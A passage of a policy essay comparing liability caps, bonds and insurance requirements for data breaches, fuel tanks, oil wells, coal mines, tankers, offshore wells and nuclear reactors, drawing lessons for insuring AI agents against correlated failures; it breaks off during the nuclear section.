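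The 2025 breaches persuaded companies to buy more insurance, but mostly of kinds the law doesn't require. In the first half of 2026, premiums for comprehensive cyber policies at five large insurers rose 43.5% from a year earlier, while premiums for the compulsory cover fell 2.7% (박 (2026), in *공공재 전락한 '개인정보'…걸음마도 못 뗀 한국 '사이버보험'*). Comprehensive policies can also pay for a firm's own recovery, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean more money for victims.

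### Why the steps stop at a million people

The small size of the insurance market is probably one reason the law does not require much larger policies. 박 cites expert estimates that premiums for all cyber insurance in Korea total 60 to 65 billion won a year. Paying 100,000 won to everyone affected by the Coupang breach would take about 60 years of those premiums. Some insurers also avoid the companies with the most data. Chubb's brochure lists web portals, social networks, airlines and cryptocurrency exchanges among the businesses it will not cover. If the law required policies of a trillion won, firms might be unable to buy them.

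Lawmakers may also have assumed that big companies can pay claims themselves. Coupang probably can. The regulator put its maximum fine, 3% of sales, at 1.36 trillion won, which implies annual sales of about 45 trillion won. Claims of 3.7 trillion won would be about 8% of that. But the top tier starts at sales of 80 billion won. For a company with sales of 100 billion won that held data on as many people as Coupang, the same claims would be 37 times its annual sales.

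The Act lets firms hold reserves instead of insurance, so the size of the insurance market is a weaker objection than it looks. If the minimum kept rising at 1,000 won a person, the rate it reaches at a million people, Coupang would have had to set aside 37.5 billion won, less than 0.1% of its annual sales. That would cover only 1% of the possible awards, but it would pay 375,000 people instead of 10,000. The reserve would have to be protected from the firm's other creditors, or it could be gone when victims needed it.

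In March 2025 the regulator announced an amendment that would limit the insurance duty to firms with sales of at least 150 billion won and data on at least a million people, which would leave only about 200 companies. All of them would be in the top tier, so unless the table also changed, each would face the same 1 billion won requirement, much like California's flat $5 million. The amendment would also exempt smaller firms, which are the most likely to be unable to pay for a breach.

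By June 2026 the regulator was consulting insurers on letting the policies pay for voluntary compensation, such as Coupang's vouchers. 박 (2026) reports in *쿠팡 5000원 쿠폰도 보험으로?* that critics thought this missed the underlying problem. With a limit of 1 billion won, the insurance would have paid for 20,000 of Coupang's 33.7 million vouchers.

### Fines that keep rising

Fines in Korea do grow with the size of the company. The regulator fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won and Coupang 624.7 billion won, hundreds of times what the compulsory insurance would have paid. Part of Coupang's fine was for collecting people's browsing records without a proper legal basis.

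Since September 11, 2026, the maximum fine for the worst cases has been 10% of total sales. *기타정책동향*, a briefing by the law firm Hwawoo, lists harm to 10 million or more people among the grounds for this higher maximum. For Coupang, 10% of sales would be about 4.5 trillion won, more than the 3.7 trillion won that all its victims could have claimed.

The threat of such a fine gives a rich company a strong reason to protect its data. The regulator is also preparing to cut the base amount of a fine by up to 40% for firms that can document three years of spending on data protection, unless the violation was deliberate or grossly negligent (최 (2026), in *개보위 "예산·인력·점검 투자 입증시 과징금 최대 40% 감경"*). The reduction works like an insurer's discount for careful customers.

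But if a firm can pay neither damages nor a fine, the fine deters it no better than damages would. Fines also go to the state, so a firm with little money may have even less left for victims after paying one. The regulator's chair plans to put the income from fines into a fund for victims, which would help compensate them but would not deter firms that cannot pay.

### Counting the users of an AI service

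For data breaches, the number of people is a good measure of exposure. An official can multiply it by the usual award to roughly estimate the largest possible bill in advance, which is much harder for a fleet of robotaxis. Korea's rule is weak in the amounts it requires, and a regulator could easily repeat that mistake for AI services. Under the Korean table, an AI company holding the conversations and files of 300 million people would need the same 1 billion won as one with a million users, which is about 3 won for each of the 300 million.

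The top tier of such a rule matters most. Coupang's breach affected 37.5 million people, as many as 3,750 breaches of 10,000 people each. Adding another tier would not help much. If the minimum doubled again at 10 million people, Coupang's cover would have been 2 billion won, or 53 won per person affected. The minimum has to keep rising in proportion to the number of users, because one breach can affect all of them.

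A rule for AI would also need a more recent count of users. Korea uses the firm's average number of users over the last three months of the previous year, along with the previous year's sales. Under the same rule, an AI service that launched in January and had 50 million users by June would have no duty to insure until the following year.

The number of accounts can also understate the number of people whose data is exposed. The regulator eventually counted about 37.5 million people in the Coupang breach, including at least 4.33 million non-members whose details were in delivery addresses that members had saved. The gap could be far wider for an AI agent that reads its user's email, because it handles data about everyone who writes to that user.

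The number of users is a much less suitable measure of the harm agents do by acting. One customer may run a single agent that drafts letters, while another runs ten thousand that move money, and each would count as one user.

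## Fuel tanks, oil wells and coal mines: bonds counted by site, and what happened when they were raised

Like an AI agent, a fuel tank or an oil well can cause damage by itself, and one company may own thousands. US regulators have long used the number of such sites to decide how much money an owner must be able to show. The required sums rise much more slowly than the number of sites, as in South Korea's data-breach rule. The evidence of their effect on behaviour is better, though, because an economist measured what changed after Texas extended its bond requirement to every oil and gas operator in 2002.

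### Two sums for any number of tanks

Owners of underground petroleum tanks must show that they can pay to clean up a leak and to compensate anyone it harms. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Amount and scope of required financial responsibility*, uses two exposure measures. The per-occurrence sum depends on the kind of site. It is $1 million for filling stations and for sites that handle more than 10,000 gallons a month, and $500,000 for the rest. The yearly aggregate depends on the number of tanks:

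| Tanks | Yearly aggregate | Aggregate per tank | Average leaks it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1,000,000 | 8 |
| 100 | $1 million | $10,000 | 8 |
| 101 | $2 million | $19,802 | 16 |
| 5,000 | $2 million | $400 | 16 |

The last column uses an average clean-up cost of $125,000, a National Research Council figure cited by Boomhower (2015) in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*. An owner with 100 tanks has enough cover for 8% of them to leak in a year, while an owner with 5,000 has enough for about 0.3%. If 1% of tanks leaked each year, the larger owner would have 50 leaks and a bill of $6.25 million, three times its cover. This shortfall arises even if the tanks leak independently.

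The total also depends on how the owner arranges its insurance, because the aggregate for each policy depends on the number of tanks that policy covers. A chain with 5,000 tanks needs $2 million of cover if it insures them all under one policy, but $50 million if it buys 50 policies of 100 tanks each. Some discount for pooling makes sense when leaks are independent, but it is hard to see why the same tanks should need 25 times as much cover when they are split among 50 policies.

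Two other details would be useful in a rule for AI. Legal defence costs do not count toward the required sum, so an owner can't meet the requirement with money that its lawyers may use up. The regulation also states that the required amounts do not limit the owner's liability, so nobody can treat the floor as a cap. An owner that passes 100 tanks has until the next anniversary of its policy to double its cover, a delay that would transfer badly to AI for the same reason as South Korea's yearly count of users.

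Insurance for tanks does seem to reduce leaks. Boomhower describes a 2011 study by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, which found fewer leaks in seven states after tank owners there had to buy private insurance. The researchers had only state-level totals, so they could not tell whether owners had become more careful or the careless ones had closed.

### One bond for all of an operator's wells

An oil or gas well needs a cement plug at the end of its life to protect groundwater and stop methane from escaping. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). If the operator goes out of business before plugging a well, it leaves an orphan well, and the public may have to pay.

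Texas requires operators to post bonds against this. Under the system Boomhower studied, an operator could post $2 for each foot of well depth or choose a blanket bond, a single sum covering all its wells. Texas Statutes set the blanket bond at $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. The table compares the two methods for wells of 3,300 feet, the average depth in 2001.

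| Wells | Blanket bond | Blanket bond per well | Bond at $2 a foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $6,600 |
| 10 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $66,000 |
| 99 | $50,000 | $505 | $653,400 |
| 100 | $250,000 | $2,500 | $660,000 |
| 1,000 | $250,000 | $250 | $6.6 million |

An operator with four or more average wells would choose the blanket bond. That bond increases fivefold at the hundredth well but doesn't increase for the next 900. At 1,000 wells, the bond per well is little more than 1% of the cost of even a cheap plugging job.

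Setting bonds by the number of wells also ignores how much wells differ. Raimi and Cilento (2026), in *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, found that clean-up costs in six states ranged from $1,000 to more than $1 million. They put the total cost at about $145 million and the benefits at $30 million to $40 million, though they had limited data and warn that the results are sensitive to their assumptions. If they are roughly right, a bond large enough to plug every well would sometimes pay for work that costs more than it is worth. They think the most harmful wells should come first.

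### The federal increase and its reversal

The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to oil and gas companies, also accepts blanket bonds. For decades its minimum was $10,000 for the wells on one lease, or $25,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state. The campaign group Public Citizen cites a 2019 government audit that put the average bond at $2,122 a well. That is 3% of the bureau's average clean-up cost of $71,000, as quoted in WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*.

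In 2024 the bureau raised the minimums to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, it also began reviewing whether each bond was adequate, and it can demand more from an operator with weak finances or a record of violations. The statewide minimum used to cover about a third of one average clean-up and now covers seven. But it is still a flat sum, so an operator with 1,000 wells in a state has only $500 of cover for each unless the bureau asks for more.

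Operators have not yet had to meet the new statewide minimum, because the bureau postponed the June 22, 2026 deadline for existing bonds by a year (Bureau of Land Management's *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*). On June 24, 2026, it proposed going back to the old minimums (Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing*, 2026). The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, notes that small operators had complained about the higher bonds. The Interior Department argues that the increase raised costs and penalised energy development, and it has invited ideas for "a fair long-term approach" (Bureau of Land Management's *Interior Advances Revisions to Oil and Gas Leasing and Waste Prevention Rules*).

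The change was still a proposal in late August 2026. *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds* (Groetzinger, 2026) reports that 99.5% of 15,822 public comments opposed it. The count comes from a group that also opposes the change, and people who are content with a proposal seldom comment. *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* (Bolster, 2026) reports that Wyoming ranchers were among those unhappy about the lower bonds.

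### What happened when Texas made everyone post a bond

Texas first required bonds in 1991, but an operator with a clean four-year record could pay $100 a year instead, and operators took this option in 76% of licence renewals over the following decade. A law passed in June 2001 ended the $100 option but, according to the Texas Legislature, allowed two costlier alternatives until September 2004: a $1,000 fee, available only if the regulator found that bonds were not available at a reasonable price, or an annual fee of 12.5% of the bond's value.

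Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the staggered introduction of the requirement in Texas to measure its effects. Each operator renews its licence every year, in a month that the regulator assigns. The requirement applied from an operator's first renewal after February 2002, so some operators needed a bond in March 2002 and others not until February 2003. Firms with different renewal months were similar in size. Boomhower could therefore compare how many firms left the industry just before and just after the requirement began, and compare production in the same month between firms that already had a bond and firms that did not yet need one.

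About 5 to 7 in every 100 operators left because of the requirement. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives estimates of 5.3 and 6.6 percentage points, and 7.5 when operators in neighbouring Louisiana serve as a comparison group. Nearly all the extra departures were of small firms:

| Size of operator | Left in the year before | Left in the year of the change |
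|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Most of their wells kept producing under new owners. In an earlier version of the study, Boomhower found that firms leaving in 2002 transferred about 88% of their leases, the tracts where they had the right to drill. Small firms that stayed reduced their output by about 5%, while large firms did not.

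The number of wells orphaned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three. Per lease, the number fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest four-fifths of firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smaller firms. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

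### How much of this was deterrence

The evidence that the bonds drove firms out is stronger than the evidence that they prevented pollution. Because violations and blowouts are rare, Boomhower could not use the staggered renewals and instead compared several years before the law with several years after it. The comparison starts when the law passed in June 2001, assuming that firms began taking more care early to get a cheaper bond. Another change that summer could have produced the same pattern. Boomhower checked every other rule the Texas regulator adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes. The Louisiana comparison also makes a national cause less likely, though it reduces the estimated effect on blowouts.

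Most of the improvement seems to have come from firms that stayed in business and became more careful, and deterrence is the obvious explanation. The departure of the worst firms could also have reduced pollution, and many of them did leave. In the earlier version, departing firms had 42% more violations per well than firms that stayed, and they were more than twice as likely to face plugging costs of over two years' revenue. But the estimates for firms that stayed show violations still falling by 16%, compared with 19% for all firms, and blowouts by 62%, compared with 67%.

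The bonds had a surprisingly large effect for their size. Boomhower roughly estimates the expected damage from one orphan well at $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. For an operator with ten wells, the bond was $2,500 a well, or about 2% of the expected damage.

The price of the bond probably mattered more than its size. Sureties usually charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, but could charge operators with weak finances or a poor safety record 10% to 15% or more. A $25,000 bond could then cost a safe operator $250 a year and a risky one $3,750. The smallest fifth of firms had yearly revenue of less than about $27,000, so the higher price could take a seventh of a firm's revenue or more. A surety could also demand collateral. Even a well-run firm had a reason to avoid claims, because an operator has to repay whatever its surety pays out. In effect, each operator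 had to persuade a surety that it was a reasonable risk before it could renew its licence.

For AI, this suggests that even a modest requirement may do some good if the guarantor examines each company and charges accordingly. The study is much weaker evidence on how large a bond should be or how it should grow, because for most operators Texas extended the same three tiers to firms that had posted nothing, rather than raising an existing bond. Boomhower doesn't test whether doubling the sums would have reduced pollution further, or whether a charge for each well would have worked better than tiers.

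The results for large firms are also ambiguous. Their violations hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). These firms may already have been careful because they had assets to lose, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. Or a $250,000 bond may have been too small to influence a company with hundreds of wells. If so, a larger bond might have had an effect that this study could not detect.

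Boomhower's theoretical model also assumes that accidents at different sites are independent. A firm with many sites is then less likely to go bankrupt, because money from the sites without accidents helps cover the damage at the others. This assumption is reasonable for wells that leak one at a time, but it would be a poor one for a million copies of one AI agent. The copies could fail together, so the largest operator could be the one most likely to owe more than it has.

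### Selling wells to weaker owners

A single bond for all of an operator's wells creates another problem when wells are sold. In Texas, an operator that grows from 20 wells to 90 by buying old ones keeps the same $50,000 bond, so its cover per well drops from $2,500 to $556. The seller no longer has to pay to plug the wells it sold.

In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year. Low-earning wells changed hands more often and tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not changed hands. The gap was widest where one small firm had sold to another.

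Some of these sales are probably efficient, since a small firm with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer, and wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. But low costs would not explain why the idle wells stayed unplugged. The more likely reason is that the buyers had less money to lose by abandoning them.

A large buyer isn't necessarily safer. Diversified Energy owned roughly 68,000 wells and had a market value of $1.14 billion, according to *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). That is about $16,800 a well, less than the $20,000 at the low end of typical plugging costs. The market value already reflects the clean-up costs investors expect the company to pay, and the company won't have to plug every well at once. Even so, a fall in gas prices could leave it with very little money to spare. If all its wells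 were in Texas, a blanket bond covering them would provide less than $4 a well.

AI agents are easier to transfer than wells. A developer could license its model to a small company that runs the riskiest agents, and a requirement that applied only to the operator would depend on the small company's assets. A rule could keep the seller liable if the buyer can't pay, or require new cover for each transferred agent or well so that nobody could add risk under an existing bond for free.

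### Coal mines and the companies that guarantee them

Before they start mining, coal companies in the United States must guarantee that they will restore the land. Federal law lets states accept a self-bond, a company's own promise to pay, if the company passes tests of financial strength. Many of the largest producers relied on self-bonds. Then Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016.

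The tests examined each company separately, but the companies sold the same product and had borrowed heavily to expand, so they got into trouble together when coal prices fell. Peabody and Arch later replaced their self-bonds with surety bonds, and the states avoided the worst outcome. The episode still showed the risk of self-insurance, because a company is least able to pay when its whole industry is in trouble, which is when the state is most likely to need the money.

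A surety bond avoids this problem only if the surety can pay. In West Virginia one surety, Indemnity National, backed a large share of the state's coal bonds. Its clients included ERP Environmental Fund, which had taken over mines from another bankrupt producer, Patriot Coal, and collapsed in 2020. West Virginia has a fund to pay for restoration that bonds don't cover, but officials feared it couldn't cover ERP's mines. They asked a court to appoint a receiver for the company, which let them avoid immediately cancelling its permits and calling in its bonds.

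The fund draws much of its income from a tax on each ton of coal. A slump in coal can therefore bankrupt the mining companies, weaken the surety that guarantees them and shrink the fund that backs both.

Suppose a surety with $100 million has written bonds of $25 million each for 20 mining companies, so it can pay for four failures in a year. If each company has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.26%, and the surety looks sound. Now suppose there is a slump one year in ten, when each company has a 32% chance of failing, compared with 2% in other years. The average chance of failure is still 5%, but the chance of five or more failures rises to about 8%, more than 30 times as high. In a slump year, the surety would expect claims of about $160 million.

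Each bond in this example is large enough on its own. A regulator who checked the 20 certificates one by one would count $500 million of cover, but only $100 million exists. The regulator would also need to know how much the surety has guaranteed in total and whether its clients are likely to fail together.

Regulators may also hesitate to act once they depend on weak companies. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports that regulators ease enforcement because a strict order could push a struggling firm into liquidation and leave the public with the bill. The pressure to ease enforcement would be greater if one firm's failure could also bankrupt the surety backing many others.

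A state could reduce the danger by limiting the share of bonds that any one surety may write, or by requiring sureties to hold enough capital to survive the failure of several clients at once. Spreading the bonds among ten sureties would help less if all ten dealt mainly in coal. An AI regulator would face the same problem with guarantors whose clients all run agents on the same model, even if the clients are in unrelated industries.

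## Oil tankers and offshore wells: caps and guarantees set by tonnage and by the worst possible spill

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Under the Act, the owner or operator of a ship or well must pay for an oil spill even if not at fault, but in most cases only up to a cap. A tanker's cap rises with its size, and its owner must show in advance that it can pay that much. An offshore well has a flat cap on damages and a separate guarantee that rises with the largest spill the well could cause. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 cost hundreds of times more than either the cap or the guarantee.

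### How a tanker's cap grows

A tanker's liability cap depends on its gross tonnage, which measures internal volume rather than weight. The U.S. Coast Guard's *33 CFR Part 138* sets the rate for double-hull tankers at $2,500 per gross ton. The cap is at least about $5.4 million for those of up to 3,000 gross tons and $21.5 million for larger ones.

| Gross tons | At $2,500 a ton | Actual cap | Cap per ton |
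|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.5 million | $5.4 million | $5,380 |
| 3,000 | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | $2,500 |
| 3,001 | $7.5 million | $21.5 million | $7,171 |
| 10,000 | $25 million | $25 million | $2,500 |
| 100,000 | $250 million | $250 million | $2,500 |

Above about 8,600 tons, the minimum no longer matters and the cap rises in proportion to the ship's tonnage. The rate also depends on the ship's design, and is $4,000 a ton for single-hulled tankers, which leak more easily.

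The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 originally set the rate for tanker liability caps at $1,200 a ton, and it stayed there until Congress raised it in 2006. The Act called for regular inflation adjustments, but the government had never made one, according to FreightWaves' *GAO recommends Coast Guard adjust oil spill cleanup liability limit*, which covers a report by Congress's audit office. A cap set per AI agent would probably go out of date much faster, because the damage an agent can do depends on its abilities and permissions as well as on prices.

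The owner proves it can pay by obtaining a Certificate of Financial Responsibility. The certificate must also cover a separate amount for hazardous substance spills, which adds $30 million for a 100,000-ton tanker. The authorities can turn away, detain or seize a ship that lacks a certificate. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* (2021) extended this requirement to all tankers over 100 tons.

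Self-insurance is harder here than for a self-driving car company in California. A shipowner's net worth and working capital (cash and other short-term assets minus short-term debts) must each cover the full sum. The owner can count only assets in the United States but must subtract debts worldwide. Ships don't count as working capital, so an owner can't rely entirely on property that the accident might destroy.

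### One sum for a whole fleet

Under the Act, as published on FindLaw, an owner of several ships only has to show that it can pay the cap for the ship with the highest one. A company with 50 double-hulled tankers of 100,000 tons each must therefore show that it can pay $250 million for oil spills, the same as a company with one. The cap still applies to each incident, so two spills could cost the larger company $500 million.

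This is reasonable if ships spill independently and the fleet is not very large. Suppose each tanker has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a spill that reaches its cap. The chance of two or more such spills in a year is about 0.12% for a fleet of 50 tankers. It would be about 26% for 1,000 tankers, but tanker companies have far fewer ships than that.

Ships occasionally fail together. In December 2024, a single storm in the Kerch Strait wrecked the Volgoneft 212 and the Volgoneft 239, two old tankers of the same Soviet design. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists both as open cases. If one company had owned both ships under the American rule, it would have had to show only enough money to cover one.

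Copies of an AI model are far more alike than two old tankers. In the first section's example, each of a million agents had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. If each agent counted as a ship, the developer would have to show it could pay $1 million, but it could expect to owe $100 million in an average year and $10 billion if a shared flaw surfaced.

The fleet rule, which requires an owner to show a guarantee only for the ship with the highest cap, would work better for AI if all the agents running on one model counted as a single ship. A tanker's cap is set for the whole ship rather than for each cargo tank because one collision can empty several tanks, and one flaw in a model could likewise affect all its agents. A developer with a million agents on one model and 200,000 on another would then need a guarantee large enough for the million. This would be safe only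 if the two models fail independently, which is doubtful if they share training data or tools.

The rule is stricter for a company that guarantees other shipowners, such as a parent company backing its subsidiaries. It must have enough to cover the largest ship of every owner it backs, all at once. If those ships need $250 million, $100 million and $50 million, the guarantor must have $400 million. West Virginia had no such protection when one surety backed much of its coal industry. Insurers don't have to pass this test, although the U.S. Coast Guard reviews their finances every year.

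### A guarantee based on the worst case

For offshore wells, exposure is measured by the largest spill the facility could cause. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which regulates drilling in federal waters, lists the coverage amounts required there in *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes*.

| Worst-case spill | Guarantee | Guarantee per barrel at the top of the tier |
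|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 and up to 35,000 barrels | $35 million | $1,000 |
| Up to 70,000 barrels | $70 million | $1,000 |
| Up to 105,000 barrels | $105 million | $1,000 |
| Over 105,000 barrels | $150 million | No top |

These tiers replaced a flat $35 million requirement, according to the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the bureau's predecessor, which introduced them. The regulator can move a risky facility up one or more tiers, but it cannot require more than $150 million, according to the regulation as posted on CustomsMobile.

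Basing cover on the worst possible spill has an advantage over counting wells, because one deep, high-pressure well can do more harm than hundreds of nearly empty ones. But the worst-case figure comes from the operator's own spill plan, and an operator just above a threshold can avoid carrying $35 million or more of cover by lowering its estimate slightly. A regulator therefore needs the expertise to check the estimate.

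For AI agents, the equivalent of the worst possible spill might be the most money they could lose before anyone could stop them. If 100,000 agents can each move $10,000 a day and the company needs a day to shut them down, the worst case is $1 billion. The company could halve that figure by halving the agents' spending limits or by cutting the shutdown time to 12 hours. Either change would make the agents safer, whereas relabelling software versions or splitting an insurance policy would not.

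The cap on damages is separate from the guarantee. Under the Act, as published in govinfo's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, the operator of an offshore facility must pay all clean-up costs plus up to $75 million for other losses, such as ruined fishing seasons. Regulators adjust this cap for inflation, and it has been about $168 million since 2023. Because clean-up costs are not capped, the operator can owe far more than the highest guarantee even when the cap applies.

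### What Deepwater Horizon cost

In April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. A federal court later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, about 30 times the volume at which the top tier begins. By early 2018, BP estimated its total cost at about $65 billion.

The highest guarantee, $150 million, would have covered about 0.2% of what the spill cost BP. The damages cap was then $75 million, or about 0.1% of the cost. Even if the guarantee had kept rising at $1,000 a barrel, it would have reached only $3.19 billion, or 5% of the cost, because the spill cost BP about $20,000 a barrel.

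The total includes billions of dollars in fines, which the guarantee was never meant to cover. But within two months of the blowout, BP agreed to set up a fund of $20 billion, 133 times the highest guarantee, for claims and other costs.

BP could pay because it was one of the largest companies in the world. It promised not to use the cap to refuse legitimate claims, suspended its dividend and sold assets to raise money. An operator worth $2 billion could have drilled the same well with the same $150 million guarantee, and everything it owned would have covered about 3% of what BP paid.

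A federal fund, set up to draw on a tax on oil, can pay some of the claims that a company does not. It can now spend up to $1.5 billion on one incident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*. That is ten times the highest guarantee but only about 2% of BP's costs.

### What lifts the cap

A company loses its cap if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule, including by an employee or contractor. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the clean-up. In 2014 a federal court found BP grossly negligent, so it could not have relied on the cap even if it had wanted to.

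The cap therefore mainly protects companies that follow the rules. They can reclaim from the federal fund what they spend above their cap, while a company that breaks a rule and causes a spill owes the full amount. This preserves much of the incentive to be careful, as long as the rules cover the precautions that matter. Drilling has detailed rules. If a law gave AI developers the same terms before such rules existed, victims would have to prove gross negligence or misconduct to recover more than the cap.

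Even when a tanker owner loses its liability cap, its guarantor owes no more than the sum it guaranteed, and can refuse to pay anything if the owner's wilful misconduct caused the spill. Victims may then be left with an unlimited claim against only the owner, who may have little money.

### A levy on every tonne of oil

Most coastal countries outside the United States use an international system in which shipowners and the companies that receive oil share the cost of a spill. The shipowner pays first, up to a cap that depends on the ship's tonnage. According to IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), the cap is about $6 million for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus $838 for each further ton, up to a maximum of $119 million for ships of 140,000 tons or more. A 100,000-ton tanker has a cap of about $86 million, a third of the American figure. The owner loses the cap only if it intended the damage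 or acted recklessly, knowing that damage was likely, so even a grossly negligent owner can keep it.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay claims above the shipowner's cap. They bring the total available for one spill to about $270 million, or almost $1 billion in the 34 countries that have joined a supplementary fund. No spill has yet needed the supplementary fund.

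The money comes from every company in a member country that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Each pays a levy per tonne, calculated by dividing the total needed by all the tonnes received. For the general fund, that was £8 million divided by 1.445 billion tonnes, or about half a penny a tonne, according to IOPC Funds (2025). Three further levies for particular spills brought the total due by March 2026 to about 2.4 pence a tonne. A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years owed about £236,000.

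The levies for particular spills are retrospective premiums, which companies across an industry owe only after one of them has an accident. Each company's share depends on the oil it received in the year before the spill, so it can't reduce its bill by receiving less oil afterwards. Any money left over goes back to the companies. After the Erika sank off France in 1999, they paid £118 million and later got £51.2 million back.

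The system can also pay victims when nobody else will. In February 2024, a barge called the Gulfstream capsized off Tobago. It had no insurer, and at the end of 2025 investigators were still not certain who owned it. By then, victims had filed $48.5 million in claims and the IOPC Funds had begun paying them. A similar fund could help people who lose money because of an AI agent that nobody can trace.

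But the levy gives an oil company no reason to choose safer ships, since it pays the same per tonne whichever ships carry its oil. The system also depends on member countries reporting tonnages honestly. At the end of 2025, 30 of them had not filed all their reports, and the Dominican Republic was missing 26 years of reports. The funds may now estimate the missing figures, and they delay paying a government's own claims if its reports are two or more years overdue.

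The claims also show that tonnage can be a poor guide to harm. The Princess Empress, a tanker of only 508 tons, sank in the Philippines in 2023 and damaged the livelihoods of tens of thousands of people, many of them in fishing. By the end of 2025 the IOPC Funds had paid 2.4 billion pesos (about $41 million), nearly seven times the shipowner's cap. The harm depended much more on where the oil went than on the size of the ship. Tanker owners have voluntarily agreed to reimburse up to about $27 million after a spill from a small ship, which partly corrects the low cap.

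### Who benefits from a cap

Supporters of caps argue that no insurer can promise an unlimited sum. With a cap, insurers know the most a ship can cost them. The 13 mutual insurers in one international group cover about 90% of the world's tanker tonnage. In exchange for the cap, victims need not prove fault, a bargain similar to the one Congress offered the nuclear industry. Victims of a tanker spill can claim directly from the insurer, and most claims against the international funds settle out of court. Claiming was harder for Korean victims of data breaches, who obtained ten insurance payouts in five years.

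A liability cap may also keep rich companies in the business by making their costs predictable. Without one, the richest companies may sell their riskiest operations to companies with almost no assets, as happened with old oil wells.

The main argument against caps is that they make a rich company behave like a judgment-proof one. Suppose a well has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damages, apart from clean-up costs. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but a $75 million cap reduces the operator's expected liability to $75,000 a year. The operator will probably skip precautions that cost far less than the harm they would prevent, unless a rule requires them.

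How the cap grows determines whether it subsidises large operations in particular. Under a flat $75 million cap, an operator pays three-quarters of the damages from a $100 million accident but less than 1% of those from a $10 billion accident, so the most dangerous wells get the largest subsidy. A tanker's cap rises with its size, and some of the worst shortfalls have involved small vessels. According to FreightWaves, the audit office's report found that the cap for tank barges was low compared with the average cost of a spill. If AI agents fail together, the harm probably grows at least as fast as the number of agents, so a flat or slowly rising cap would favour the largest developers.

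The need for insurance is a good reason to cap the cover a company must buy, but a weak reason to cap its liability. The American rule for underground fuel tanks requires a set amount of cover without capping the owner's liability, and tank owners can still get insurance. A liability cap mainly protects companies like BP, which can pay far more than any insurer has promised. It makes little difference to a poor company, which could not pay much more anyway.

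A liability cap for AI would also have to define an incident. Oil law caps liability for each spill, and spills are usually easy to tell apart. A faulty update shared by a million agents could count as one incident or a million. Insurance policies with per-occurrence limits raise the same question. European product law once let countries avoid it by setting a single cap for all injuries from identical defects.

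## Nuclear reactors: a formula of power and nearby population, and a debt shared by the whole industry

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of an American nuclear reactor can owe about $158 million for an accident at another company's reactor. Congress passed the Act in 1957 to guarantee money for the victims of a nuclear accident and to persuade companies to build reactors despite the risk of enormous claims. Like the Oil Pollution Act, it caps liability, but the nuclear cap rises with the number of reactors in the country. Small reactors follow a different rule, which multiplies a reactor's power by a factor for the nearby population.

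### What each layer pays

The first layer is private insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, requires $500 million of cover for each site with a reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit, so an accident that cost $400 million would leave $100 million under the same policy.

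The second layer consists of retrospective premiums. If damages exceed $500 million, the owner of every large reactor owes an equal share of the excess. The regulation on eCFR limits this share to $158.026 million per reactor for one accident, and to $24.714 million in any one year. An owner that owed the full amount would be paying for more than six years.

The pool has 95 members: 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1, a closed reactor in California that still takes part. The most the two layers can provide for one accident is

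95 × $158.026 million + $500 million = $15.5 billion

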